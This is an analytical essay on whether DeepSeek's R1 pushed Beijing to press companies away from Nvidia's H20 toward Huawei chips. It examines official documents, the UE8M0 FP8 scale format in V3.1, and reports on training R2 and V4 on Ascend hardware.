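# DeepSeek, Chinese AI chips and Beijing's pressure on Nvidia in 2025

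## Nvidia's H20, China's chip policy and the arrival of DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started it in 2023. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the leading American ones, and became a national success within weeks. The same year, Chinese regulators called in Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market for AI chips, to explain the security of the H20, the chip it makes for Chinese customers. They also reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy it. Officials reportedly urged DeepSeek to use chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics group. In August DeepSeek released a model with a number format that it said suited upcoming Chinese chips.

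The explanation that DeepSeek proved China could build first-rate AI, and so gave the state the confidence to push Nvidia out, depends on two claims. A comparison with 2024 can show whether the pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips rose in 2025. Whether it would have risen less without DeepSeek can't be observed, so the evidence has to be indirect: the order of events, the reasons officials gave, and whatever else changed in the same months. Much else did change, including US policy on the H20. Between April and August, the US government blocked sales of the chip, allowed them again and attached a fee to them.

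### AI chips and the American rules

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of multiplications at once. Language models need this because they consist of billions of numbers, called weights, and producing each word involves arithmetic on a large share of them. Training means building a model by adjusting those weights over weeks or months, and inference means running the finished model for its users. Training is much harder on hardware because thousands of chips work on the same model and keep exchanging results, so slow connections or a single crash can hold up all of them. For inference, a company can spread its users over many smaller groups of machines.

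A Chinese chip can therefore be good enough for inference well before it is good enough for training. *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024) relays reports that in 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for example, was already running models on Huawei's Ascend 910B and planned to train one on it, though one source complained that Huawei delivered too slowly. ByteDance denied that it was working on a new model.

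The speed of each chip is only part of Nvidia's advantage. According to *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study from MERICS, a Berlin institute that researches China, Huawei's 910B roughly matches Nvidia's older A100 in its specifications but is less useful in practice. Nvidia's chips are far easier to link together, and most developers have written their models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so leaving Nvidia means rewriting code. Huawei's substitute, CANN, crashes often, and a model adapted to the 910B needs significant changes before it will run on a later Ascend chip, so a company that switches to Huawei has to rework its code again when it upgrades.

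The present US controls on exporting AI chips to China date from October 2022 and cut Chinese buyers off from Nvidia's A100 and newer H100. Nvidia then made the H800 to comply with the rules, but the US government barred that too in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, uses Hopper, the same design generation as the H100, but with much lower computing speed to satisfy the rules. Its memory stayed fast, which makes it better for inference than for training. MERICS estimates that Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in China in 2024, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips, even though Huawei's were cheaper.

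In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for H20 exports to China and indicated that it would presume against granting one. It reversed itself in July, as Free Malaysia Today's *China urges local firms not to use Nvidia's H20 chips* (2025) notes, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Between April and July the American rules kept the H20 out of China, so Chinese officials had little reason to discourage new orders. Reports of official notices against the chip appeared in August, soon after the American reversal. What looks like a sudden hardening of Chinese policy may therefore be partly an older policy that became relevant again once Chinese firms could expect to buy the H20.

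### Chinese chip policy before R1

China has backed its chip industry since at least 2014, when it set up a state investment fund for semiconductors, known as the Big Fund. The fund's first phase had 139 billion yuan and its second 204 billion, MERICS reports, and the third, announced in May 2024, had about 340 billion (some $47 billion). Party documents describe the policy's aim with a stock phrase, *zizhu kekong*, translated as "independent and controllable", "autonomous and controllable" or, in Caixin Global (2024), "self-supporting and risk-controllable". In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic direction for several years, applied the phrase to industrial supply chains. Its decision, excerpted in Geopolitechs' *Tech Policy in the Decision of China's 3rd Plenary*, lists integrated circuits first among the key industries for this effort.

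The best evidence from before R1 that Beijing tried to influence companies' chip purchases is a Bloomberg report of 27 September 2024, carried by the Taipei Times (2024). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that over the preceding months several regulators, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had discouraged companies from buying the H20. The regulators used window guidance, meaning unpublished, informal instructions without the force of law. They wanted companies to buy from Huawei and from Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, instead, and a trade group passed on the same message.

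The sources said officials were acting to help Chinese chipmakers win market share and to prepare Chinese AI companies in case the US tightened its rules again. Beijing had stopped short of a ban, they said, because it did not want to handicap its own AI start-ups or worsen relations with the US. Officials would tolerate a company's purchase of foreign chips if it needed them to build the best possible AI system.

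One source said that some companies were ignoring the guidance and rushing to buy H20s before an expected American ban, while also buying Huawei chips to please Beijing. Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose more than 30% from a year earlier to about $3.7 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2024. That quarter overlaps only partly with the months of guidance the sources described, but the million H20s Nvidia sold over the whole year suggest that the guidance had limited effect.

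This account rests on anonymous sources. Nvidia declined to comment, and the Chinese ministries did not answer. Investors still believed it, and Cambricon's shares rose by the maximum the exchange allows in a day, according to Bloomberg's *China AI Chip Leader Soars 20% Limit as Beijing Warns on Nvidia* (2024). The account also fits with the state's approach to the car industry. Daum News' *China pressures firms to drop Nvidia AI chips* reports that earlier in 2024 the same ministry had told electric-car makers such as BYD to favour Chinese chips.

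By the autumn of 2024, four months before R1, Chinese officials had singled out the H20 by name and were steering companies away from it. R1 therefore cannot explain the direction of the policy, but it might explain why the policy became more forceful, moving from advice that companies could quietly work around to something closer to an order.

### R1 and its reception in Beijing

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in late December 2024. R1, which followed on 20 January 2025, built on V3 with added training in step-by-step reasoning and performed about as well as o1, then OpenAI's reasoning model. R1's efficiency startled people abroad. DeepSeek said it had needed only 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. MERICS adds that the company reportedly also had 10,000 A100s, and that others believe it had many more Nvidia chips than either figure suggests. Because all of these chips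 were American, R1 showed that a Chinese company could do a great deal with limited chips, but not whether it could do so with Chinese ones.

Liang met China's premier, Li Qiang, on the day of R1's release. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, he had the company publish the model around noon and then left for Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound, to attend a symposium on the premier's annual work report. He was the only guest from a company that builds language models. The next such guest came a year later, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. The invitation to the January meeting must have gone out before the public had seen R1, so the meeting is very unlikely to have been a response to the model, though accounts of DeepSeek's rise often treat it as one. V3, or DeepSeek's growing reputation at home,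 is the better explanation.

Liang's meeting with Xi Jinping came after R1's success, at a symposium Xi held for private entrepreneurs on 17 February. CGTN (2025) describes state television footage showing Liang in the room with Jack Ma of Alibaba and Pony Ma of Tencent. Enthusiasm for AI had by then set off a rally in Chinese shares, which made one Hong Kong index of Chinese companies the best performer in the world (Fortune, 2025). Liang attended but apparently did not speak. TechNode Global's *Global Times* report names six entrepreneurs who offered Xi advice, including Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, and the head of the chip designer Will Semiconductor. If anyone argued for Chinese chips that day, it was more likely Ren than Liang.

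R1 also made the shortage of chips more visible. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so any company with enough hardware could offer it, and many tried. In February the Chinese testing project SuperCLUE compared 18 platforms that served R1 to users in China. MERICS describes the results as poor, with slow responses and many answers that broke off or never came. Two American companies, Perplexity and together.ai, performed best, which MERICS takes as a sign of how important good chips are for running a model as well as for training it. DeepSeek's success thus gave Chinese companies a new reason to want H20s, while also giving officials reason for confidence.

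### Confidence or long habit

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, make the fullest case that DeepSeek changed the Chinese leadership's outlook. They argue that Chinese AI policy moves in a cycle, in which leaders loosen control over technology companies and ask for growth when they feel behind, then tighten control when they feel strong. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 shook their confidence, and in 2023 regulators softened a strict draft rule on generative AI after companies and scholars objected. R1 restored that confidence. Singer and Sheehan infer that tighter control may return but don't predict it, because confidence and economic growth rose and fell together in earlier cycles, and the economy was weak in 2025.

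The control the paper describes is over companies, data and what models may say. Its examples include new rules for labelling AI-generated content, provincial officials who reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and DeepSeek staff who reportedly had to surrender their passports. The paper discusses chips only as something China lacks. It mentions the American restrictions on the H20 and suggests that a lack of high-end chips may have delayed DeepSeek's next model, R2. It does not argue that confidence led officials to turn Nvidia's chips away.

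The argument could easily apply to chips too. Bloomberg reported that Beijing held back from a ban in 2024 partly because it feared for China's own start-ups. Having just seen one of those start-ups match OpenAI, China's leaders may worry less about making the others use inferior hardware. But this extends the original argument, and the shortage that Singer and Sheehan describe is evidence against it. If a lack of chips was already delaying DeepSeek's models, refusing a million H20s a year would make it harder to build on the company's success.

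According to MERICS, China pursues self-reliance at every layer of AI, from chips through programming frameworks to models, and spends most heavily on chips, where it is weakest and where foreign governments can most easily cut it off. American export controls strengthened the leadership's belief that dependence on foreign suppliers was a security risk. DeepSeek belongs to the model layer, which gets the least direct state help. MERICS describes it as a product of talented engineers and open-source software, not as a cause of chip policy.

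This account explains the 2024 guidance, which the DeepSeek story cannot. It is weaker on timing, because a drive that has run since 2014 does not by itself explain why officials would press harder in one particular summer. The obvious explanations within the MERICS account are American decisions, such as the April block on the H20. Even then, DeepSeek could have added slightly to the pressure. The two accounts mainly differ on why officials showed restraint in 2024 and what weakened that restraint.

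### Official wording on chips, 2018 to 2025

If R1 changed how the leadership thought about chips, the leadership's public documents might show a break after January 2025. The first good opportunity to check came on 25 April, when the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body of some two dozen members, held its second study session on AI. In the readout of the first, held in October 2018 and included in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi asks that core AI technologies be "firmly grasped in our own hands", and there is no mention of chips. In the 2025 readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he calls for mastering "core technologies such as high-end microchips and foundational software" and for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software.

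The wording on chips did change between the 2018 session and the one in April 2025. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, called the April session more bad news for Nvidia and more good news for Huawei. But the US blacklisted Huawei and imposed every round of its chip controls in the seven years between the two sessions, so the plenum of July 2024 is a fairer comparison. The Chinese texts from the plenum and the April session both use *zizhu kekong*, and both put chips first in a list. The April session applied to AI a demand that the party had already made of supply chains in general.

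An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk calls DeepSeek the obvious reason for the session. The contributor points out that a lecturer at an earlier session needed over three months to prepare, so planning that began in January would have ended in April. The same writer warns that such sessions usually broadcast views the leader already holds. If so, DeepSeek may well explain the choice of AI as the topic, but none of the language on chips.

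Most of the specialists who discussed the readout in DigiChina's *Forum* lean the same way. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that DeepSeek's success had not led to a strategic adjustment. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how closely the text followed earlier party messages. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society noted that the session came in the wake of DeepSeek, but read the passage on chips as a direct response to US policy. Singer came closest to disagreeing. He described a post-DeepSeek strategy of fast adoption combined with self-sufficiency across all layers of AI, which goes further on hardware than his Carnegie paper does, but he too saw the session as reinforcing existing strategy.

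The next major text, the "AI Plus" plan, was milder. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published it on 26 August 2025, and it is mostly about getting AI used in industry, farming, schools and government. Its item on computing power offers support for "breakthrough innovation in AI chips" and for the software around them, but sets no requirements for companies that buy foreign chips. Two weeks earlier, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) had reported that officials were sending companies notices against the H20. Public plans are evidently a poor gauge of how hard officials were pressing buyers, so the mild wording of this one is weak evidence that the pressure had not grown.

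The party used stronger language in October, in its proposals for the five-year plan that begins in 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)* translates the proposals as calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in a list of core technologies. Trivium China's *Beijing vows “extraordinary measures” for tech self-sufficiency* (2025) says that nobody yet knew what the measures would be, but expects a significantly more aggressive push to replace foreign technology. The list had hardly changed since the 2024 plenum. Integrated circuits still come first, followed by machine tools, instruments, basic software and advanced materials, with biomanufacturing now added. But the party now treated the whole list as more urgent. The trade conflict with the United States is a likelier reason for this than DeepSeek's model, because it affects every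 technology on the list, while an AI model gives little reason to hurry over machine tools.

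## DeepSeek's own documents: the number format of V3.1

On 21 August 2025, five days before the State Council published its AI Plus plan, DeepSeek released V3.1, an update of its V3 model. The release matters for chip policy because of two short statements about how the model stores numbers. In the model card, the technical description posted with the weights on Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models), DeepSeek writes that it trained V3.1 "using the UE8M0 FP8 scale data format" to make the model compatible with microscaling, an open industry standard for low-precision numbers. The second statement is a comment DeepSeek pinned under its announcement on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* translates it as "UE8M0 FP8 is designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips".

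DeepSeek did not name a chip maker. Jiang reports in *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency* that the company also did not say whether the chips were for training or inference, and that it did not answer a request for comment.

DeepSeek does not disclose in the model card what hardware it used for V3.1 either. According to the card, it started from the original V3 weights and trained them further on 839 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), many of them from long documents. DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, so it can't have trained V3.1 from start to finish on Chinese chips.

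### FP8 numbers and their scale factors

A developer must choose how many bits to use for each of a model's weights. FP8 formats use eight. Using fewer bits saves memory, reduces the amount of data to move and allows simpler circuits, but the numbers become less precise and cover a narrower range.

DeepSeek uses an FP8 layout called E4M3, with one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction, or mantissa. The exponent sets a power of two, and the fraction divides the gap up to the next power of two into eight steps. The available values from 256 to 448, the largest E4M3 can hold, are therefore 32 apart (256, 288, 320 and so on). The smallest positive value is 1/512.

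The numbers inside a model often fall outside this range, so the software divides them by a scale factor before storing them and multiplies by the same factor to recover them. If a whole table of numbers shares one scale and one entry is very large, the scale must also be large, and dividing by it turns the smallest entries into zero. V3 therefore gives each block of values its own scale. It stores these scales as ordinary 32-bit numbers, according to DeepSeek's notes on the V3 weights on Hugging Face.

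UE8M0 is a format for the scales. The name stands for unsigned, eight exponent bits and no mantissa bits, so a UE8M0 number can only be a power of two, from 2^−127 to 2^127. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent and leaves the digits the same, as multiplying by ten does in decimal, so the chip needs only a small adder instead of a full multiplier.

The microscaling (MX) standard uses the same format, under the name E8M0. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) defines how to multiply two blocks. The chip multiplies the stored values in pairs, adds up the results, and applies the two scales once at the end. It must repeat this for every pair of blocks, and a large calculation contains a great many. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (Mishra, Stosic and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia, explains that this takes a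 lot of extra computation in software, so a chip needs circuits made for it.

Press coverage often confused the model's weights with the scales, the numbers that multiply each block of weights. Cao's *DeepSeek’s V3.1 model emerges as ‘key pillar’ for China’s chip self-sufficiency*, for example, introduced UE8M0 as "another 8-bit format" alongside FP8. DeepSeek's own announcement added to the confusion by describing UE8M0 as a matter of "parameter precision". UE8M0 could not hold a model's weights because it cannot represent negative numbers, zero or anything between 1 and 2. The weights of V3.1 are in FP8, as V3's were, and the change to UE8M0 applies to the scales.

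### What rounding the scale does to a block

Limiting scales to powers of two loses some accuracy, and how much depends on whether the scale is rounded up or down. For a block whose largest value is 1000, the ideal scale is 1000 divided by 448, or about 2.232. With that scale, the chip stores 1000 as 448 and recovers it exactly. UE8M0 can't represent 2.232, so the scale must be rounded to 2 or 4.

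Under the MX standard, a block's scale is the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest value, divided by 256, the largest power of two in E4M3. If the largest value is 1000, the scale is 512 divided by 256, or 2. Dividing 1000 by 2 gives 500, which is too big for E4M3, so the software cuts it to 448 and the chip recovers 896. With a scale of 4, the division gives 250, which rounds to 256, the nearest E4M3 value, and the chip recovers 1024.

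| Scale | Stored value | Recovered value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.232 (exact, 32-bit) | 448 | 1000 | none |
| 2 (MX standard's rule) | 448 | 896 | −10.4% |
| 4 (rounded up) | 256 | 1024 | +2.4% |

The smaller scale also removes differences between other large values in the block. With a scale of 2, the values 900, 950 and 1000 all come back as 896, while a scale of 4 keeps them distinct, as 896, 960 and 1024. However, the larger scale turns more of the block's tiny values into zero.

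Mishra and colleagues found that a test model with 843 million weights learned less well when they followed the standard's rule than when they trained it in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Rounding the scales up removed the problem. They suspect, but have not shown directly, that the cut-off values caused it. They then trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens with rounded-up scales, and its ability to predict text stayed within 0.5% of the BF16 version.

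DeepSeek also rounds up, at least in the code for its next model, V3.2, on Hugging Face. For the block above, that code would choose a scale of 4. Nvidia departs from the published standard in the same way, but this isn't evidence of a link between the two companies, because anyone who tried both rules in training would probably choose to round up.

### The reported 75% memory saving

According to Cao, people said UE8M0 cut memory use by up to 75%, and Geopolitechs gives the same figure for memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip moves to and from memory. The figure is correct for the scale alone, which takes 8 bits instead of 32. It would also be correct for a model that moved from 32-bit weights to FP8, but V3 already used FP8.

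The saving over V3 is much smaller. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper on hardware that DeepSeek published in May 2025, describes one scale for every 128 activations, the intermediate results that a model computes from its input. With a 32-bit scale, such a block takes up 128 × 8 + 32 = 1,056 bits. An 8-bit scale reduces that to 1,032, a saving of 2.3%. For weights, one scale covers 128 by 128 values, or 16,384, so the saving is about 0.02%.

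UE8M0 saves no space on many chips. vLLM is a widely used program for running language models. The code in its *deep_gemm* documentation can pack four UE8M0 scales into 32 bits, but it does so only on Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed Hopper. On other chips, it rounds the scales to powers of two but still stores each one in 32 bits.

V3.1 also differs from the MX standard in its block size. Every format in the standard uses blocks of 32 values. V3.1 almost certainly uses blocks of 128, since DeepSeek says it has the same structure as V3, and DeepSeek's code for V3.2 still uses groups of 128. A chip built for blocks of 32 can treat each of these blocks as four smaller ones that share a scale. DeepSeek's word "compatibility" is therefore accurate, although V3.1 is not in an MX format.

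A full switch to the standard would not have saved any memory on activations. A block of 32 values with an 8-bit scale takes up 264 bits, so four blocks take up 1,056, the same as one V3 block. The gain would have been in accuracy, because four scales would fit in the space of one. DeepSeek later moved toward the standard with V4, which stores part of its weights in a 4-bit MX format, according to a model page on Hugging Face.

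The format was thus a modest change to the model. It is useful because it speeds up computation on chips with circuits for it, and when V3.1 was released, the best-known such chips were Nvidia's.

### Nvidia's use of the same format

The MX standard dates from September 2023, almost two years before DeepSeek's comment. Rouhani and colleagues worked at Microsoft, AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and none worked at a Chinese company. Nvidia then built the standard into Blackwell, whose circuits read UE8M0 scales directly.

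In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's engineers complain that the Tensor Cores on Hopper chips, the circuits that multiply tables of numbers, can't apply block scales. The chip has to send partial results to slower, general-purpose circuits for that step, and moving the data wastes time. The engineers ask chip makers to build the scaling into the Tensor Cores, and cite Blackwell's support for microscaling as a good example. They address the request to hardware designers in general, without mentioning Chinese ones.

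DeepGEMM is DeepSeek's open-source library for the multiplications that take up most of a model's computing time. According to GitHub's *DeepGEMM* page, DeepSeek added support for Blackwell on 20 July 2025, a month before it released V3.1. The library requires UE8M0 scales on Blackwell and 32-bit scales on Hopper. It runs only on Nvidia's chips, yet the V3.1 model card refers readers to it for more details about the format.

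So DeepSeek had a reason unrelated to China's chip industry to train a model with UE8M0 scales. Nvidia soon benefited from the model. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3.1 Overview* (2025) shows that the company tested it on the B200, a Blackwell chip, and offered it on its own site from 26 August.

The format doesn't show what hardware DeepSeek trained on, either. Mishra and colleagues ran their largest experiment on 3,072 Hopper chips, which have no circuits for microscaling. They converted the numbers to the MX format and back again before each multiplication, which reproduces the format's accuracy but not its speed. DeepSeek could have done something similar on its H800s, which are also Hopper chips.

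### Reasons to take the comment at its word

One weakness of the Blackwell explanation is that American export rules kept Blackwell's data-centre chips out of China. Supporting them helped foreign companies that ran DeepSeek's open models, but it did little for DeepSeek's own service unless the company had access to such chips abroad or through smugglers. Power-of-two scales bring no obvious gain on DeepSeek's H800s, because DeepGEMM requires 32-bit scales there anyway. Since DeepSeek accepted coarser scales without an obvious benefit on its own machines, it presumably expected to use other machines. Chinese chips were the easiest for it to buy, and it said it had them in mind.

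Some Chinese chips could already handle FP8. Geopolitechs lists Cambricon's 590 and 690 and the chips of Moore Threads, another Chinese designer, and cites a Phoenix News report that nearly all the country's leading chip makers were in talks with DeepSeek. But most Chinese chips supported only 16-bit floating-point numbers directly. An article on the investor site Futu says the same of most chips then in mass production, with Moore Threads as an exception. A chip that can multiply FP8 numbers may also lack circuits for UE8M0 scales and leave the scaling to slower software, as Hopper does. These lists therefore make DeepSeek's comment plausible but don't confirm it.

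MX is an open standard, so Chinese designers were as free to build it into their next chips as Nvidia was. The likeliest explanation is that DeepSeek knew some were doing so and chose a format that would suit both those chips and Blackwell. If so, the comment was right that UE8M0 would be useful on the next Chinese chips, but misleading about the format's origin, since nobody designed it for them.

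DeepSeek also had reasons to emphasise Chinese chips in its comment. It published the comment in the month when officials were reportedly sending companies notices against the H20, and after reports that it had failed to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's chips. Publicly supporting domestic hardware had no downside for DeepSeek. The comment may still be true, but DeepSeek might well have written it even if Chinese chips had been a minor consideration in the design.

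A later update of the model, V3.1-Terminus, suggests that little depended on the format yet. In its model card, DeepSeek acknowledges that one set of weights in the attention part of the model does not follow the UE8M0 format, and promises to correct this in future releases. A chip that accepted only UE8M0 scales could not use those weights until someone converted them. The conversion isn't difficult, but DeepSeek would probably have fixed the fault before release if it had been serving customers from such chips.

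### Investors' reading of the comment

Investors took the comment as news about chips. Cambricon's shares rose 20% on Friday 22 August, Jiang reports, and in Hong Kong the chip manufacturers Hua Hong and SMIC gained 18% and 10%. According to Cao, the Chinese broker Haitong Securities called the format "a key pillar for building an independent and controllable AI ecosystem", using the Communist Party's stock phrase for self-reliance. Some of the Western press claimed more than DeepSeek had. Goldman (2025), in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, wrote that DeepSeek had tuned the model to perform well on Chinese-made chips. DeepSeek had mentioned only unreleased chips and gave no performance figures for them.

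Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) argues that the markets misunderstood DeepSeek's comment. The headline implies that DeepSeek may have been telling chip makers which format to support, while investors took it to mean that the chips were nearly ready. A reader's comment under the Geopolitechs article similarly says that DeepSeek was showing it was in line with the industry, not hinting at any advance in Chinese chip manufacturing. These readings fit the technical record better than the investors' version, because a number format has no bearing on whether SMIC can make enough chips or whether thousands of them can work together without crashing.

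The size of the jump is weak evidence about the chips, because Cambricon was already a favourite with investors. It was China's best-performing stock of 2024, which Fortune (2025) attributes to enthusiasm over government support for domestic technology, and it had also jumped after Bloomberg's September 2024 report on the H20 guidance. Its shares seem to rise at any hint that Chinese companies will buy less from Nvidia, whether the hint comes from a regulator or from DeepSeek.

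The rally shows that by August 2025 a single remark from DeepSeek could raise investors' confidence in Chinese chips, and it may have impressed officials as much as investors. But the press had reported the notices against the H20 more than a week before DeepSeek released V3.1, so the remark can't have prompted them. If DeepSeek contributed to that round of pressure, it must have done so through R1 or private contacts with officials.

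## Reports on DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips

On 14 August 2025, a week before DeepSeek linked V3.1's number format to coming Chinese chips, the Financial Times reported that the company had tried and failed to train R2, its next reasoning model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025) cites three people familiar with the matter, who said that the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Ascend chips in place of Nvidia's after it released R1 in January. According to the article, DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems with Ascend and went back to Nvidia's chips for training, but kept Ascend for inference.

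Two people said that Huawei had sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, and that even with their help DeepSeek never managed a successful training run. Only one said these problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May. Another said that data labelling, or marking up examples for the model to learn from, had also taken longer than expected. DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

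Olcott and Wu don't say which authorities encouraged DeepSeek, how firmly they did so, or whether DeepSeek tried Ascend because of it. The company had its own reason to try Ascend, since American rules could cut off its supply of Nvidia chips at any time. The word "encouraged" suggests less than an order, and DeepSeek evidently felt able to return to Nvidia when Ascend didn't work.

DeepSeek had planned to launch R2 in May, so most of the delay came before Beijing warned companies off the H20 in August, although Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) places the company's move "just days after" the warnings.

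### Why training on Ascend was hard

The Financial Times reports that Chinese chips are less stable than Nvidia's, with slower links between chips and worse software. It attributes this to industry insiders in general, not to the people who described the R2 run. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* later presented these faults as DeepSeek's own explanation, which goes beyond the original report. They are still the most likely explanation, because all three hinder training more than inference.

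In training, slow links delay every chip, and a single crash stops them all until engineers restart the run from the last saved copy of the weights. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a run on 2,000 chips would stop about once a day, which is tolerable. If the chips failed ten times as often, the run would stop about every two hours, and the team would keep repeating lost work.

Part of the software problem is that training needs more code than running a model. Running a model takes only a forward pass, from input to output, while training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight. Developers can find fast, well-tested code for both on Nvidia's chips, but DeepSeek would have had to write or adapt much of it for Ascend in Huawei's CANN.

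### The Information's account of the delay

Seven weeks before the Financial Times story, the American technology news site The Information had explained the delay differently. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips* (2025), two people familiar with the situation told the site that Liang was not satisfied with R2's performance and that DeepSeek had not set a release date. A shortage of H20s, which the US had blocked in April, could also limit adoption of the model after its release.

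The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage* and TechNode both give the shortage a bigger role, presenting it as a cause of the delay itself. Reuters' version makes more sense. TechNode also relays a claim that DeepSeek had used 50,000 Hopper chips for R1, 30,000 of them H20s. That figure is probably closer to the company's whole stock than to one training run, since DeepSeek reported using only 2,048 H800s. With anything like that many chips, DeepSeek could have kept training after April, but it might have struggled to serve a rush of new users.

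The two accounts can both be true. Liang is dissatisfied in both, and Olcott and Wu add that he was pushing to spend more time on a model that could keep DeepSeek ahead. Months lost to failed runs on Ascend could explain why R2 fell short of his hopes, so the Financial Times' sources may have described the cause of the problem that The Information's sources reported. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to Huawei's chips, because only one person called them the main reason.

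SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, also blamed the use of Huawei's chips for delaying the training of DeepSeek's next model. The firm made this claim in an earlier article and repeated it in September in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which cites no source for it, so this may not be independent confirmation. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues also wrote that DeepSeek's models still produced most of their output on Western hardware. If so, "Huawei for inference" describes only a minority of DeepSeek's traffic in 2025.

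Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024. MERICS puts the 2024 figure at 200,000, so any count of Huawei's output is uncertain. Patel and colleagues expected the total to fall in 2026 because Huawei was running out of foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, and the Chinese supplier CXMT could make only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips that year. The forecast supports their case for tighter export controls, but later reports also describe a memory shortage at Huawei.

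### V4 and the hardware behind it

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, in a Pro version with 1.6 trillion weights and a Flash version with 284 billion. Much of the coverage described the release as DeepSeek's move to Chinese chips. That is partly right for running the model, but there is much less evidence that DeepSeek used Chinese chips to train it.

The main evidence about running V4 on Huawei chips comes from Huawei itself. Chow and Chen report in the South China Morning Post that, within hours of V4's release, Huawei's engineers said on a livestream that the new Ascend 950PR and 950DT chips had "day zero" support for it, meaning they could run it from the first day. DeepSeek had reportedly given Huawei a copy weeks in advance, but not Nvidia or AMD, which is unusual because chip makers normally all get time to prepare. But Huawei was not due to launch the 950DT until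 the last quarter of 2026, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), so the support can't have meant much to customers of that chip in April.

Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which US rules bar from the country. The official's claim is consistent with an earlier story from The Information, also based on unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises that story as saying that DeepSeek was developing an upcoming model on Blackwell chips that smugglers had installed in data centres abroad, then dismantled and shipped to China. Huawei and the American official could both be right, because Huawei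 claimed only part of the training of the smaller model, and Nvidia's chips could have done the rest of the work on V4.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), does not name the chips DeepSeek used in its chapters on infrastructure and pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. The report mentions Huawei in connection with one technique. V4 consists largely of sub-networks called experts, which sit on different chips, and each word fragment goes to a few of them. The technique starts calculating for some experts while data for others is still being sent. DeepSeek says it validated the technique on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, and that the technique made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. DeepSeek published only the version for Nvidia's chips.

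*DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), on the Hangzhou government's English-language site eHangzhou, cites the same passage and describes V4 as "explicitly tuned for domestic chips". A test of one inference technique on two kinds of chip is weak evidence for that. Other details in the technical report suggest that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips. DeepSeek built V4's training system on V3's, which ran on Nvidia H800s, and the report describes the backward pass in terms of "SMs", Nvidia's name for the processing units inside its chips. DeepSeek may still have used Ascend chips for some of the work, but the system its engineers describe is mainly an Nvidia one.

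The technique could nevertheless make slow links less of a handicap. If *h* is the length of the list of numbers that represents a word fragment and *d* is the internal width of an expert, each transfer to an expert takes 3*h* bytes of communication and 6*hd* operations. The chip therefore performs 2*d* operations for every byte it sends or receives, or 6,144 in V4-Pro, where *d* is 3,072. At that ratio, a chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second needs links of only about 163 gigabytes a second for this traffic, and faster links would not help with it. This suits Ascend, but also Nvidia's H800, whose links Nvidia had slowed to satisfy American rules.

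### Post-training on Ascend in Shenzhen

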